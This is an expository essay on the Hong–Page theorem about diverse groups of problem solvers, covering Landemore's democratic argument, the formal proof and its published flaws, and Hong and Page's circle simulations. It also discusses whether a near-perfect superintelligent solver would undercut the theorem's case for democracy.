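# The Hong–Page Theorem and the Near-Perfect Problem Solver

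## The argument from diversity to democracy, and the challenge of a superhuman solver

Lu Hong and Scott Page published the Hong–Page theorem, a mathematical result about group problem solving, in 2004. Under certain conditions, a group drawn at random from a large pool of competent problem solvers finds better solutions than a group of the pool's best individual performers. The best performers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places, whereas randomly drawn solvers get stuck in different places and can help each other past them.

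Some political theorists, most prominently Hélène Landemore of Yale University, use the theorem to argue that democracy makes better decisions than rule by experts. However, the theorem assumes that no solver in the pool always finds the best solution. This assumption is safe for people but less safe for a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. If the assumption fails, this argument for democracy may fail too.

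### What Hong and Page found

Page (2007) recalls in *Making the Difference* that he came across the result by accident. As an assistant professor at Caltech, he built a computer model of problem solvers "for fun" and found that random groups almost always did better than groups of the best individuals. He then brought in Hong to help work out the conditions this result requires.

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, give the example of an organization that tests 1,000 applicants for a job solving a hard problem. The scores run from 60 to 90 percent, so everyone is competent. Hong and Page set out to give conditions under which 20 applicants picked at random do better than 20 of the highest scorers, whom most people would hire. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls their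 arguments "fundamentally flawed". Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, argues that the theorem only restates its own assumptions and does not settle the hiring question.

The theorem concerns cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people represent a problem and how they search for solutions. Page gives the example of a cook whose squash soup is bland. The cook reaches for the cumin, notices the curry next to it on the rack, and adds that instead. If the jars had been arranged by color, the cook might have ended up with cinnamon. The arrangement of the rack is a way of representing the problem, and "try whatever is next to this" is a heuristic, a fixed method of looking for something better. Every solver eventually reaches a stopping point, a solution that their own method cannot improve. Someone with a different representation or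 heuristic may be able to improve on it. The theorem does not cover differences in race, gender or age, though Page thinks these often go along with cognitive differences because both come out of people's lives.

### From diverse groups to democratic government

Many defenses of democracy appeal to equality, consent or fairness. Epistemic democracy is the view that democracy is justified at least in part by its tendency to reach good decisions. Anyone who holds this view has to accept that some political decisions are better than others by a standard independent of the vote. But then some people presumably know more than others about which decisions are better, and perhaps those people should govern. Rule by those who know most is called epistocracy, and Plato's philosopher-kings are its classic form. Vandamme (2019) describes this worry as an "epistocratic challenge" because people who value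 democracy for its decisions seem bound to give it up if some other regime decides better.

The philosopher David Estlund had argued against rule by the most knowledgeable on the grounds that other citizens can reasonably object to anyone's claim to expertise. Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, is willing to let the best knower rule, because she thinks the best knower is the group as a whole. Experts may know more about particular issues, but across the range of issues a government has to decide, she expects everyone together to do better than any subset chosen in advance.

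Her argument has four steps:

1. Under certain conditions, a cognitively diverse group solves problems better than a group of the ablest individuals.
2. Political problems, or a good share of them, meet those conditions.
3. The cheapest way to get a cognitively diverse group is to include everyone.
4. So, other things being equal, inclusive rule decides better than rule by a few.

The first step is Hong and Page's theorem, which Landemore likes to explain with the film *Twelve Angry Men*. Eleven of twelve jurors start out convinced that a young man murdered his father. In Landemore's retelling (2013, *Hélène Landemore's "Democratic Reason"*), several jurors had noticed red marks on a witness's nose without knowing what to make of them. In discussion they work out that she wears glasses, that she was probably not wearing them in bed, and that her testimony is therefore worth little, and they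 acquit. The lone dissenter began with only a vague doubt and could not have worked this out by himself. The other jurors are unimpressive, including a bigot and a man who wants to leave for a baseball game.

Landemore (2012), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, supports the second step with a real case from New Haven, Connecticut, where a neighborhood had a problem with muggings on a bridge. The police posted a car nearby, but the muggings continued whenever it was away. Someone at a meeting proposed lighting the bridge. A city technician explained that a high-voltage system underneath made electric lights difficult, someone else asked about solar lamps, the city's accountant said there was no money for them, and another participant suggested applying for federal stimulus funds. The city put up three solar lamps, and as of November 2010 nobody had reported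 another mugging there. The meetings worked partly because participants shared local information, such as the technician's knowledge of the wiring, but the theorem concerns only the search for solutions, not the pooling of information that only citizens hold.

The bridge was also an easy case because everybody wanted the same thing. The theorem assumes that all solvers agree on which solutions are better and can recognize a better one when somebody proposes it. Landemore grants that much of politics is bargaining between interests or a clash of values, where neither assumption holds. She needs only some of politics to be problem solving, and she presents her case as an idealized, a priori argument that would need more support before anyone applied it to actual legislatures.

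Her own contribution is the third step. She reasons that people have different mental tools, and that nobody can pick the right mix of thinkers in advance because nobody can foresee which problems a government will face. If twelve people are more diverse than one, then 43 are more diverse than twelve, and 500 more diverse still. She calls this generalization a "Numbers Trumps Ability Theorem", but it is an unproven, though plausible, conjecture about people. Where there are too many citizens for everyone to deliberate, she would choose representatives by lottery so that the assembly reproduces the diversity of the population. Her argument about majority voting draws on a separate result about combining predictions, in which diversity matters only as much as ability. The claim that diversity matters more comes only from the problem-solving theorem.

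In a passage from her book *Democratic Reason*, quoted in *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016), Landemore holds that democracy is likely to decide better than any non-democratic procedure, "such as a council of experts or a benevolent dictator". Because this claim covers every alternative, a single exception could refute it, and the 2016 article argues that Hong and Page's own results point to some exceptions, even without AI. Landemore has kept the argument. In her 2026 book *Politics Without Politicians*, as quoted in a hostile review from the Mises Institute, *Does Democracy Require Conformity and Equality?*, she calls the theorem "much debated" but credits it with the idea that a political deliberation should perhaps include even the most ignorant citizens.

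### The four conditions

Page and Landemore both give the conditions informally, and in slightly different words.

| Condition | Page | Landemore |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | No individual solver always finds the best solution | The problem is difficult enough to need a group |
| Smart solvers | One can list all of each solver's stopping points | Solvers are "not too dumb", so their stopping points are not too bad |
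| Diverse solvers | For any solution short of the best, some solvers can find an improvement | Solvers think very differently, and the only stopping point they all share is the best solution |
| Large pool | The pool is large and the teams have more than a handful of members | The same, so that a random team is more diverse than a team of the best |

In the second row, the table obscures that being able to list a solver's stopping points is a much weaker requirement than the solver being any good. Romaniega points out that a solver who answers every question with the worst possible solution meets the weaker requirement, since the list has only one item. He also complains that the formal theorem depends on several conditions besides these four, and that Page and Landemore leave them out.

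The third condition requires only that, wherever the group is stuck, somebody can find a small improvement, after which somebody else can find the next. Nobody has to be able to leap straight to the best solution. Page explains the fourth condition with a pool of only 15 people. The best ten make up most of the pool, so they are bound to be diverse already, and a random ten has no advantage over them.

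He argues for the first condition by supposing that one solver always finds the best solution. The group of the best solvers then contains that solver, so it always finds the best solution too, and no other group can beat it. For example, a firm with a standard engineering question can ask an engineer who knows the answer, but it needs a team to design an aircraft engine.

### How a superintelligence could break the argument

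A problem's difficulty depends as much on who is in the pool of solvers as on the problem itself, though Page and Landemore both write as if it belonged to the problem. A problem that every engineer alive sometimes fails to solve is difficult for a pool of engineers. The same problem no longer meets the theorem's difficulty condition once the pool includes a solver who always gets it right. Hong and Page had in mind a population of "problem solvers of limited ability".

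The challenge is that the theorem favors a diverse group over the best individuals only where even the best individual sometimes fails. A superintelligence might not fail on the problems that governments face, in which case the theorem gives no reason to expect an elected parliament, a citizens' assembly or an entire electorate to decide better than the superintelligence would alone. Landemore's reply to epistocracy, that the group is the best knower, does not work against a ruler who knows better than the group.

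Page presents his four conditions as sufficient, but says diversity can also win under others. If the pool of solvers is too small, for example, the theorem doesn't apply, but the diverse group may still do better for some other reason. A solver that always finds the best solution violates the first condition and also rules out this possibility, because no group can do better.

*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, "individually or collectively". It argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to this kind of rule, though it defends democracy on other, moral grounds. By definition, such an AI has the superiority over the group that Landemore denies to any human elite. Whether a real system could have that superiority is a harder question, and the answer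 depends on how the system errs, if it errs at all.

A superhuman solver might reach the best solution from every starting point. The hard-problem condition, which says that no single solver always does this, would then be false. Every political problem that has a best solution would be like a standard engineering question, and it would be sensible to ask the solver for the answer.

A more modest possibility is a near-perfect solver, which fails to find the optimal solution from only a small share of starting points. Because it sometimes fails, it satisfies the first condition as Page words it, and a diverse group could in principle still do better. But in a footnote to that condition, Page writes that if the best solver finds the optimal solution 99.9 percent of the time, the randomly selected group will not outperform the group of the best. He gives no proof there, and the remark is hard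 to reconcile with the condition. The group would clearly have very little to add, since the best solver would need help only one time in a thousand.

In the remaining case, the superintelligence could be far from perfect, making a fair number of mistakes that people can neither spot nor repair. The hard-problem condition then holds but the diversity condition fails, because the system would sometimes stop at a solution that is not the best but that no human could improve on. If nobody on the jury in *Twelve Angry Men* had noticed the marks on the witness's nose, they could have argued for another week and still believed her. Citizens advising a superintelligence would be in the same position when its errors were beyond them, and adding more citizens would help only if one of them could see what the others had missed.

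## What the Hong–Page theorem assumes and how the proof works

Page and Landemore's four conditions state the theorem's formal assumptions informally. Weymark (2015), in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy*, complains that the informal statements aimed at democratic theorists are inaccurate and have led to misguided criticism. The formal version is short, and only it shows exactly where the proof depends on the best solver making mistakes.

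### The model

Hong and Page start from a finite set X of possible solutions to a problem, such as all possible designs for a gasoline engine. A value function V gives every solution a score between 0 and 1 (for an engine, its efficiency), and all solvers share the same V. Exactly one solution, the global optimum x*, scores 1.

An agent is a problem solver reduced to a record of where its searches end. Formally, it is a function φ from X to X: if the agent starts at solution x, then φ(x) is its stopping point. The agent's way of representing the problem and its heuristic no longer appear separately, since only their joint result matters. Every agent obeys two rules:

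- V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) for every x. A search never ends at a worse solution than the one it started from.
- φ(φ(x)) = φ(x) for every x. An agent gains nothing from a second run.

By the first rule, an agent that starts at x* stays there, because every other solution is worse. All agents in the model therefore recognize the best solution.

Each search starts at a random solution, and ν(x) is the probability that it starts at x. Hong and Page assume that ν is the same for all agents and that every solution has some chance of being the start. An agent's ability is its average score over all starting points:

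ability(φ) = Σ ν(x) · V(φ(x)), summed over every x in X.

Φ stands for the pool, the set of all the different types of agent. Hong and Page make three assumptions about it.

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | For every φ in Φ there is an x in X with φ(x) ≠ x* | Every agent fails to reach the global optimum from at least one starting point |
| Diversity | For every x ≠ x* there is a φ in Φ with φ(x) ≠ x | For every solution short of the global optimum, some agent moves away from it |
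| Uniqueness | Exactly one φ in Φ maximizes ability(φ) | Exactly one type of agent has the highest ability |

The difficulty assumption applies to each agent separately, while the diversity assumption applies to the pool as a whole. The diversity assumption does not measure how different the agents are from one another. Two agents can be enough to satisfy it, but it fails if all the agents get stuck at the same suboptimal solution, even if there are a thousand of them with very different methods.

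Hong and Page require that a group can get stuck only at a solution where every member would stop. One way to meet this requirement is for the agents to work as a relay, in which one searches until it stops, the next starts from there, and they keep taking turns until none of them can find a better solution.

Romaniega gives a small example with four solutions and three agents. Each agent's column shows where the agent stops when it starts from the solution in a given row.

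| Start | V | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | B | A | B |
| B | 1/2 | B | C | B |
| C | 3/4 | D | C | C |
| D | 1 | D | D | D |
| **Ability** | | 3/4 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

All four starting points are equally likely, so agent 1's ability is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4. The other two average 11/16. All three assumptions hold, because agent 1 alone has the highest ability, each agent fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point, and from each of A, B and C at least one agent moves to a better solution.

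Suppose agents 1 and 2 start at A. Agent 1 moves to B and stops, agent 2 takes over and moves to C, and agent 1 then moves to D. This pair reaches D from every starting point, so it scores 1. Agents 1 and 3 together score only 3/4, the same as agent 1 alone, because both of them stop at B. Although agents 2 and 3 have the same ability, only agent 2 improves on agent 1's score when paired with it.

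Leaving ties aside, the diversity assumption also requires that some agent can move from the second-best solution to x*, the only better one. In a problem with only two solutions, that agent succeeds from every starting point, which contradicts the difficulty assumption. The theorem therefore cannot apply to a choice between two options, the "binary decisions" of Weymark's title. Landemore's favorite example, the jury, faces such a choice between guilty and not guilty. The theorem could at most apply to a question with more than two possible answers that the jurors discuss before the verdict, such as how the witness came to testify as she did.

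### The theorem and its proof

The theorem compares two groups of the same size, N1. Let μ be a probability distribution over the types in the pool that gives every type some chance of selection. The first group consists of N1 agents drawn at random according to μ. The second consists of the N1 agents with the highest ability from a separate, larger draw of N agents. The same type can come up any number of times in either draw.

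Hong and Page prove that, with probability one, there are sizes N1 and N, with N larger than N1, for which the random group performs better than the group of the best problem solvers. These sizes depend on the draws, so the theorem does not guarantee that a random group of 20, or of any other size fixed beforehand, will do better.

The proof begins with the random group. Take any solution x other than x*. By the diversity assumption, at least one type of agent moves away from x. If m is the probability of drawing the rarest type in the pool, a randomly drawn agent is stuck at x with probability at most 1 − m. The draws are independent, so n agents are all stuck at x with probability at most (1 − m)ⁿ. With k solutions in X, the probability that the n agents share any stopping point besides x* is at most

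(k − 1)(1 − m)ⁿ.

This shrinks toward zero as the group grows, fast enough for Hong and Page to apply the Borel–Cantelli lemma from probability theory and conclude that the group's performance tends to 1 with probability one. In Romaniega's example, a group always reaches D once it contains both agent 1 and agent 2. If all three types are equally likely, ten random draws include both agents about 96.5 percent of the time.

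The best N1 agents, by contrast, are all copies of one agent when the draw is large enough. By the uniqueness assumption, a single type has the highest ability. By the law of large numbers, that type's share of a large draw is close to its probability under μ, so a large enough draw contains at least N1 copies of it. Hong and Page make N at least 2·N1 divided by that probability. Since an agent gains nothing from a second run, its copies cannot improve on its stopping points, and the group performs exactly as well as one copy would. In the example, a group of ten requires a draw of at least 60. About 20 of these will be agent 1, so the best ten are almost certainly all agent 1, and together they score 3/4.

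The last step is to compare the two groups. Let ε be 1 minus the best agent's ability. By the difficulty assumption, the best agent fails to reach x* from at least one starting point. That starting point has a positive probability, and the solution where the agent stops scores less than 1, so ε is greater than zero. Since the random group's performance tends to 1, it exceeds 1 − ε at some size. Let N1 be that size, and choose N large enough to fill the other group with copies of the best agent. That group scores exactly 1 − ε, which is less than the random group's score, and this completes the proof.

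The proof uses the difficulty assumption only to make the inequality in that last step strict. If ε were zero, the random group would have to score above 1 to win, and no solution scores that high. The step works for any positive ε, however small, but the random group can never win by more than ε. In Romaniega's example, it can win by at most 1/4.

### Two gaps in the published version

The theorem, as Hong and Page published it, is false. Thompson found a counterexample, which appears here with the scores scaled to a maximum of 1, as in Romaniega's version.

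| Start | V | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | D | C | B |
| B | 2/3 | B | C | B |
| C | 2/3 | C | C | B |
| D | 1 | D | D | D |
| **Ability** | | 5/6 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Solutions B and C have the same score. Agent 2 moves from B to C, and agent 3 moves from C back to B. Both moves count as moving away, so the diversity assumption holds, as do the other two. But no agent can get from B or C to D, so a group that starts at either one can move between them forever without improving its score. All three agents together do at best as well as agent 1 alone, and they do worse if agent 2 or agent 3 goes first from A. No choice of N1 and N makes the theorem true here.

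The mistake is that Hong and Page's formal diversity assumption is weaker than their description of it. They describe it as meaning that when one agent gets stuck, another can find an improvement, but the formal version requires only that another agent can move. Thompson repairs the theorem by also assuming that V is one-to-one, meaning that no two solutions have the same score. Every move is then an improvement, because a search never lowers the score.

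Page objected in a 2015 letter that the counterexample breaks the condition he had given in his book, under which some solvers can always find a solution of higher value. Romaniega answers that the book does not contain this wording. It requires only that every solution short of the best fails to be a local optimum for some of the solvers. This answer is a bit unfair to Page, because the 2004 paper uses "local optimum" in two senses. In its informal presentation of the model, the term means a solution from which the agent sees nothing of higher value. B and C are local optima for all three agents in that sense, so Page is right that the counterexample breaks his condition. Thompson is right under the sense used in the section containing the theorem, where a local optimum is a solution at which an agent's search can end.

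Another defender, Daniel Kuehn, proposed a tie-breaking rule, arguing that shoppers still leave the store when they are indifferent between one more apple and one more orange. As Romaniega points out, this misses the problem, because a tie-breaking rule can determine whether the group ends at B or C but can't get anyone to D.

The error is easy to fix and does not affect the idea behind the theorem. One can either rule out ties or formally require that, for each solution other than x*, some agent finds a strictly better one. Romaniega thinks the second fix shows that the theorem needs someone more capable at the point where the others fail, whether or not one calls that diversity.

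The second gap concerns the uniqueness assumption, which Hong and Page say holds automatically if V is one-to-one and all starting points are equally likely. Romaniega shows that this is false as well. Suppose four solutions A, B, C and D score 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. One agent moves from C to D but gets stuck at A and B. Another moves from A and B to C and gets stuck there. Each has an ability of 0.625. Together they always reach D, so no random group can beat a group of the best that includes both. An exact tie like this requires a coincidence in the scores, so the assumption is mathematically plausible. But nobody can measure people's abilities exactly, so in practice "the best" would usually be several different people whom a test cannot tell apart.

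### A team of identical copies

The proof depends on the best group consisting of copies of a single agent. Thompson retells it with a six-sided die, where each face stands for one of six agents and agent 1 is the best. Fifty throws very probably produce a group that contains all six agents. The best 50 of 10,000 throws are very probably all copies of agent 1. The first group outperforms the second. But this means choosing 50 problem solvers from among six, which makes no sense if the six are people.

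The hiring example has the same problem. With 1,000 applicants equally likely to be drawn, it takes about 7,500 draws on average to get every applicant at least once. The pool would need roughly 7.5 million applicants to supply 7,500 copies of the top scorer. The random group needs only enough agents to beat the best one, not everyone. But in an example with 12 agents, Romaniega estimates that it takes about 17 draws on average to get the best agent and one suitable helper, and about 36 to get everybody. Both numbers exceed the 12 agents available. The theorem therefore cannot settle the hiring question, where all the applicants are different people.

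Without copies of agents, the best group can outperform a random one. Suppose there is only one of each agent in Romaniega's four-solution example, and compare the best two with a random two. Agents 2 and 3 tie for second place, so the best pair is agent 1 with either of them. Those two pairs score 1 and 3/4, an average of 7/8. A random pair could also be agents 2 and 3, who score 13/16 together, and this lowers the random average to 41/48, slightly below 7/8. The difference is tiny and the example is artificial, but it satisfies all the assumptions.

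The assumption that copies add nothing is also a strange description of people. Thompson remarks that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, which ten humans would be unlikely to do. Romaniega asks whether someone with a hard problem and a magic wand should conjure up one Terence Tao, the mathematician, or a hundred. In the model, the other 99 would add nothing. Real mathematicians of identical talent would divide up the work, and even a single one would usually get further with more time. If copies can help one another in either way, the proof no longer works, because the best group's performance no longer has to stay at 1 − ε.

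Hong and Page anticipated part of this, calling the identical agents an artifact of the simple version with finitely many solutions. In a more general version, they say, the best agents are similar but not necessarily the same. Romaniega replies that the copies come from drawing the same types repeatedly, which happens in the general version too. That version also requires the extra assumption that the best agents cluster closely around the very best one. The theorem gives no evidence that the best problem solvers think alike, because their similarity is built into the way the second group is formed, though they may well think alike if they went to the same schools and passed the same exams.

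### Whether the theorem only restates its premises

Thompson and Romaniega both conclude that the theorem is trivial. Thompson reduces it to a short argument. Any one agent sometimes fails, and many copies of the best agent do no better than one. All the agents together always succeed, so they do better than many copies of the best agent. She thinks nobody should be even mildly surprised that the best agent plus some helpers beats the best agent alone.

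Romaniega reaches the same conclusion without any probability theory. The best agent searches first, and from at least one starting point it stops short of x*. By the diversity assumption, some other agent can improve on that solution. This second agent never lowers the score from any other starting point, so the two together beat the best agent alone. The random draws only ensure that a large enough group will contain both agents, which would be true of any objects drawn the same way.

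In his four-solution example, a group without agent 1 can outperform agent 1, although he writes that it cannot. Agents 2 and 3 get from A to B to C before they are stuck, so they end at C from every starting point except D. Their score of 13/16 beats agent 1's 12/16. Two weaker agents can therefore outperform the best one without its help, which is the kind of thing people hope to learn from the theorem. But the theorem guarantees a win only for groups so large that they normally contain the best agent as well.

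Landemore and Sakai (2024), in *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, concede that on some level the result is as trivial as its critics claim, but they call the charge unfair because every theorem is contained in its premises. They compare it to the Condorcet jury theorem about majority voting. If voters judge independently and each is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. This also follows from its premises, yet it surprises most people. Landemore and Sakai think the Hong–Page theorem is similarly surprising because it goes against our faith in experts.

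They are right about theorems in general, but this doesn't answer the objection, which is about how much of the conclusion is already in the premises before anyone does any mathematics. Condorcet's premises concern individual voters, and it takes a calculation to find out what they imply for a group. If each voter is right 51 percent of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74 percent of the time and a majority of 10,001 about 98 percent. The diversity assumption, by contrast, is already a statement about the group. If someone in the group can improve on any solution short of the best, and there are only finitely many solutions, then of course the group eventually reaches the best one.

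Another problem with the appeal to surprise is that Hong and Page did not prove the claim that surprises people, which is about teams of different experts. Landemore has called it amazing that a random group of people who think differently should do better than "a bunch of Einsteins". That would be amazing if the Einsteins were different geniuses, but in the theorem they are copies of a single problem solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. Because the copies are identical, they cannot help one another.

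The premises also assume considerable ability, since no agent ever makes a solution worse. Landemore has argued that one more uninformed voice will not pollute the outcome of a deliberation and will at most delay it. In the model, this is true of a newcomer who speaks after the others have stopped, but only because of that assumption. Romaniega drops it by letting one member of a diverse group make a single solution worse, and he treats it as a deadlock when one agent undoes another's change. The diverse group then sometimes gets stuck, while a group chosen for ability always reaches the best solution. He calls this result "ability trumps diversity", but his able group still needs some diversity. For every solution from which its members can't all reach the best one in one go, it must include someone who can move on from it, and none of its members ever makes a solution worse.

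Romaniega also argues that if Landemore accepts the assumptions, she must accept a stronger conclusion than she wants. Under those assumptions, a large enough random group always finds the best solution and always ends in unanimous agreement, which is more than just beating the best agent. But Landemore writes that deliberation "rarely produces unanimity". She could reply, as she does elsewhere, that the model is an idealization. The theorem would then guarantee the result only for the idealized model, and she would need some other reason to think that real assemblies come close enough to it.

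The critics are mostly right about the theorem, but calling it a pure restatement slightly exaggerates, because it takes a short argument to get from single improvements to the best solution. More modest readings survive the criticism quite well. Conor Mayo-Wilson thinks the result refutes the idea that choosing the best individuals is by definition the way to get the best team. One coherent model where this fails is enough to refute it, however artificial the model is. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem does not literally apply in realistic cases and that diversity "doesn't really trump ability". He wants to keep the mechanism behind it, which he calls baton-passing, in which one person takes a problem as far as they can and someone else carries it further. He thinks this happens in more situations than the theorem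 covers, including bargaining between people who want different things. It still requires that the first person stops short of the best solution and that someone else can make progress from there.

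## What counts as ability in the Hong–Page model

The theorem defines ability as an agent's average score over all starting points, regardless of how the agent searches. Hong and Page's computer simulation, from the same 2004 paper as the theorem, gives a more concrete picture of an able agent. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) regard the simulation as the main support for the claim that diversity beats ability. Thompson's counterexample to the theorem does not affect the simulation.

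### The circle simulation

The problem is a circle of 2,000 points, each representing a possible solution. Each point has a random value between 0 and 100, unrelated to the values around it. An agent's heuristic is a list of three different distances from 1 to 12, such as (3, 8, 2). Because order matters, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents.

An agent checks the point that lies its first distance clockwise and moves there if the value is higher. It then tries its second distance, its third, its first again, and so on, until none of the three leads to a higher value. *Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the agent (3, 8, 2) starting at point 1,987. It checks point 1,990, finds a lower value and stays. It then checks point 1,995, finds a higher value and moves. From there it checks points 1,997, 1,998 and, past the end of the circle,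 3. All three have lower values, so it stops at point 1,995, which has a value of 82.

The agent does this from each of the 2,000 points, and its ability is the average value of the points where it stops. Members of a group search in relay, and Hong and Page scored the group in the same way. They compared the agents with the highest individual scores against agents picked at random, and averaged the results over 50 trials. To measure a group's diversity, they counted, for each pair of members, how many of the three places in their lists hold different numbers.

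| Group | Score of the best | Score of the random group | Diversity of the best | Diversity of the random group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, distances up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| Twenty agents, distances up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| Ten agents, distances up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

The random group's lead shrinks from about two points to one when the groups grow from ten agents to twenty. The pool still has only 1,320 agents, so the best twenty include lower-ranked agents and are more varied. Allowing distances up to 20 enlarges the pool to 6,840 agents, and the lead grows to about two and a half points. Hong and Page report similar results for circles of 200 to 10,000 points and for agents with two to seven distances.

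The result is easy to reproduce. Grim and colleagues ran the simulation on 1,000 random circles with groups of nine. The random groups averaged 94.82 and the groups of the best agents averaged 92.53. The random group scored higher on 97.6 percent of the circles.

### A contest between near-equals

The agents in this contest differ very little in ability. In a run that Hong and Page describe as representative, the best of the 1,320 agents scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The ten best agents averaged 87.1 individually and the ten random agents 85.6, a difference of 1.5 points. Working together raised the best agents' score by 6.1 points and the random agents' by 9.1, which is two to three times the gap between the best and worst individual agents. The applicants in the hiring example, by contrast, differ by as much as 30 points.

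The scores are so close because all the agents have the same limits. From any point, each can check only three others, all within 12 steps. Page calls them "bounded problem solvers" in *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*, a University of Michigan news item about an earlier version of the work.

Holman and colleagues list several abilities that the simulation leaves out. Some agents might have more tools than others, as Page thinks people with high IQ scores do. They might plan several moves ahead, like a chess player, or temporarily accept a worse solution to reach a better one. They might also understand the problem better, which for Page means arranging its solutions well. Someone who understood it perfectly would line them up from worst to best. In the simulation, all the agents share a single arrangement, which is useless because they can't infer anything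 about a solution's neighbors from its value.

These agents score well below the highest value on the circle, which averages about 99.95 when there are 2,000 random values. An agent that could compare every point would beat both groups by more than five points alone. Hong and Page did not include such an agent in the pool. Their simulation shows that a varied group can make up for a 1.5-point deficit in individual ability, but it does not test a large deficit.

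Even all 1,320 agents together would usually miss the best solution, which the theorem does not lead one to expect. No agent can look further than 12 steps, so all of them get stuck at any point that is higher than the next 12. On average this is true of one point in 13, or about 154 of the 2,000, and only one of these is the global optimum. The simulation therefore violates the theorem's diversity assumption, as Grim and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Hong and Page present the theorem as the logic behind the simulation, but it can only be part of the explanation. *The Power of Diversity over Large Solution Spaces*, a later paper on agents of limited ability, reports something similar in a different model. According to its abstract, even a team of arbitrary size may fail if its members are not creative enough.

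### Are the agents smart?

Page and Landemore both say the solvers must be smart, or at least not too dumb. Hong and Page call the agents "intelligent" in their 2004 paper, but mean only that an agent never makes a solution worse and that the agent's stopping points can be listed.

The listing requirement excludes no agent, since the published theorem assumes a finite number of solutions. An agent that never moves from its starting point satisfies both requirements. On the circle it would score about 50, the average value of a random point.

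Suppose this idle agent joins the three agents in Romaniega's four-solution example and makes up 97 percent of the population, while each of the others makes up 1 percent. All the assumptions still hold, so the theorem does too. But ten random draws would include both agent 1 and agent 2 less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 96.5 percent before. The group would need about 120 members for an even chance of including both. This is consistent with the theorem because its random group can grow as large as necessary, but a real assembly can't.

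The word "smart" fits the simulation better, since even the worst agent in the representative run scored 84.3. That score is still modest, because the best of four random points would average 80. Landemore's requirement that stopping points should not be too bad is sensible to ask of citizens, but the proof does not depend on it.

### Ability that carries over to new problems

In ordinary language, an able person can do something more than once. Grim and colleagues argue that the best agents in the simulation would fail this test. They list the nine best agents on each of ten random circles. All nine on the first circle have both 4 and 12 among their distances, but none of the best agents on the second or third circle has either. Over 100 circles, every distance was about equally common among the best agents. The best agents on a circle are those whose distances happen to suit that circle's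 random numbers, so Grim and colleagues suggest calling them the "luckiest" rather than the ablest.

Holman and colleagues tested this by cutting the circle in half and comparing each agent's performance on the two halves. Performance on the first half explained only 1 percent of the variation in performance on the second. They compare the agents to the wine judges whom Robert Hodgson studied at the California State Fair. Hodgson secretly served the judges the same wine several times. About a tenth rated it consistently in any given year, but consistency in one year did not predict consistency in the next.

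An agent on a random circle can't do much better than this, because the values have no pattern to understand. However clever it is, it can improve its results only by checking more points. Grim and colleagues made the circle smoother so that skill could make a difference. They assigned random values to only some of the points and connected these with straight lines. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the points given random values, except that a factor of 0 means the original circle.

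On smoother circles, the same kinds of agent consistently do best. At a smoothing factor of 6, nearly all of the nine best agents have both 1 and 12 among their distances. A step of 1 lets an agent climb a slope to the top, and a step of 12 gives it the best chance of jumping over a valley. These agents have something like expertise, since their methods work on any circle of that smoothness.

With distances up to 12 and groups of nine, random groups win below a smoothing factor of 4, and the best agents regain the lead above it. The margin is tiny. At a factor of 6, the best agents average 0.760 and the random groups 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both scores are much lower than on the random circle because many of the valleys are now too wide for any agent to cross.

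Real expertise is not enough to give the best agents the lead over random groups. In Holman and colleagues' version of the test, the correlation between an agent's performance on the two halves of the circle is already 0.93 at a smoothing factor of 2 and 0.95 at a factor of 3, so performance on one half explains 86 to 90 percent of the variation on the other. Random groups still win at both settings. These figures, which come from Grim and colleagues' own research group, don't quite support Grim and colleagues' conclusion that diversity beats ability only where it is unclear that the best performers have any expertise.

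A superintelligence's ability is general, so it resembles the experts on the smooth circles much more than the lucky winners on the random one. A random group's victory over lucky agents is therefore weak evidence about how people would fare against a superintelligence. The smooth circles are better evidence, but they don't include a large gap in ability either. The experts there have only three distances each, like the other agents, and know no more about the circle.

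### Why random groups win

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, explain the original result by noting that a random group tries almost every distance. They found that the members of a random group of ten together have all 12 distances in nearly half of cases. A direct count gives 46 percent, with only one distance missing in another 41 percent.

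As a group, the best agents have far fewer different distances than random agents do. In Grim and colleagues' list of the nine best agents on each of ten random circles, each group has between four and seven of the 12 distances, with an average of 5.6, while nine random agents would have about 11. The random group's advantage lies in the number of distances it has, and a single agent with all 12 would have the same advantage.

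Thompson attributed the random groups' success to randomness rather than diversity, since random methods often do well in computing. Grim and colleagues tested this by assembling groups that covered as many distances as possible. These groups clearly beat the random ones, although they were chosen less randomly. Grim and colleagues report that *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), by their co-author Daniel Singer, makes the same case at greater length. Singer shows that, on some measures of diversity, diverse groups reliably beat random groups.

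Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares two heuristics place by place, so it counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, even though both check the same three distances. Thompson could therefore find groups with the highest possible diversity on that measure that were no better than random ones. If Singer is right, people are useful to a much abler agent only insofar as they have tools it lacks, so thinking differently is not enough if the agent can already reach every solution they can.

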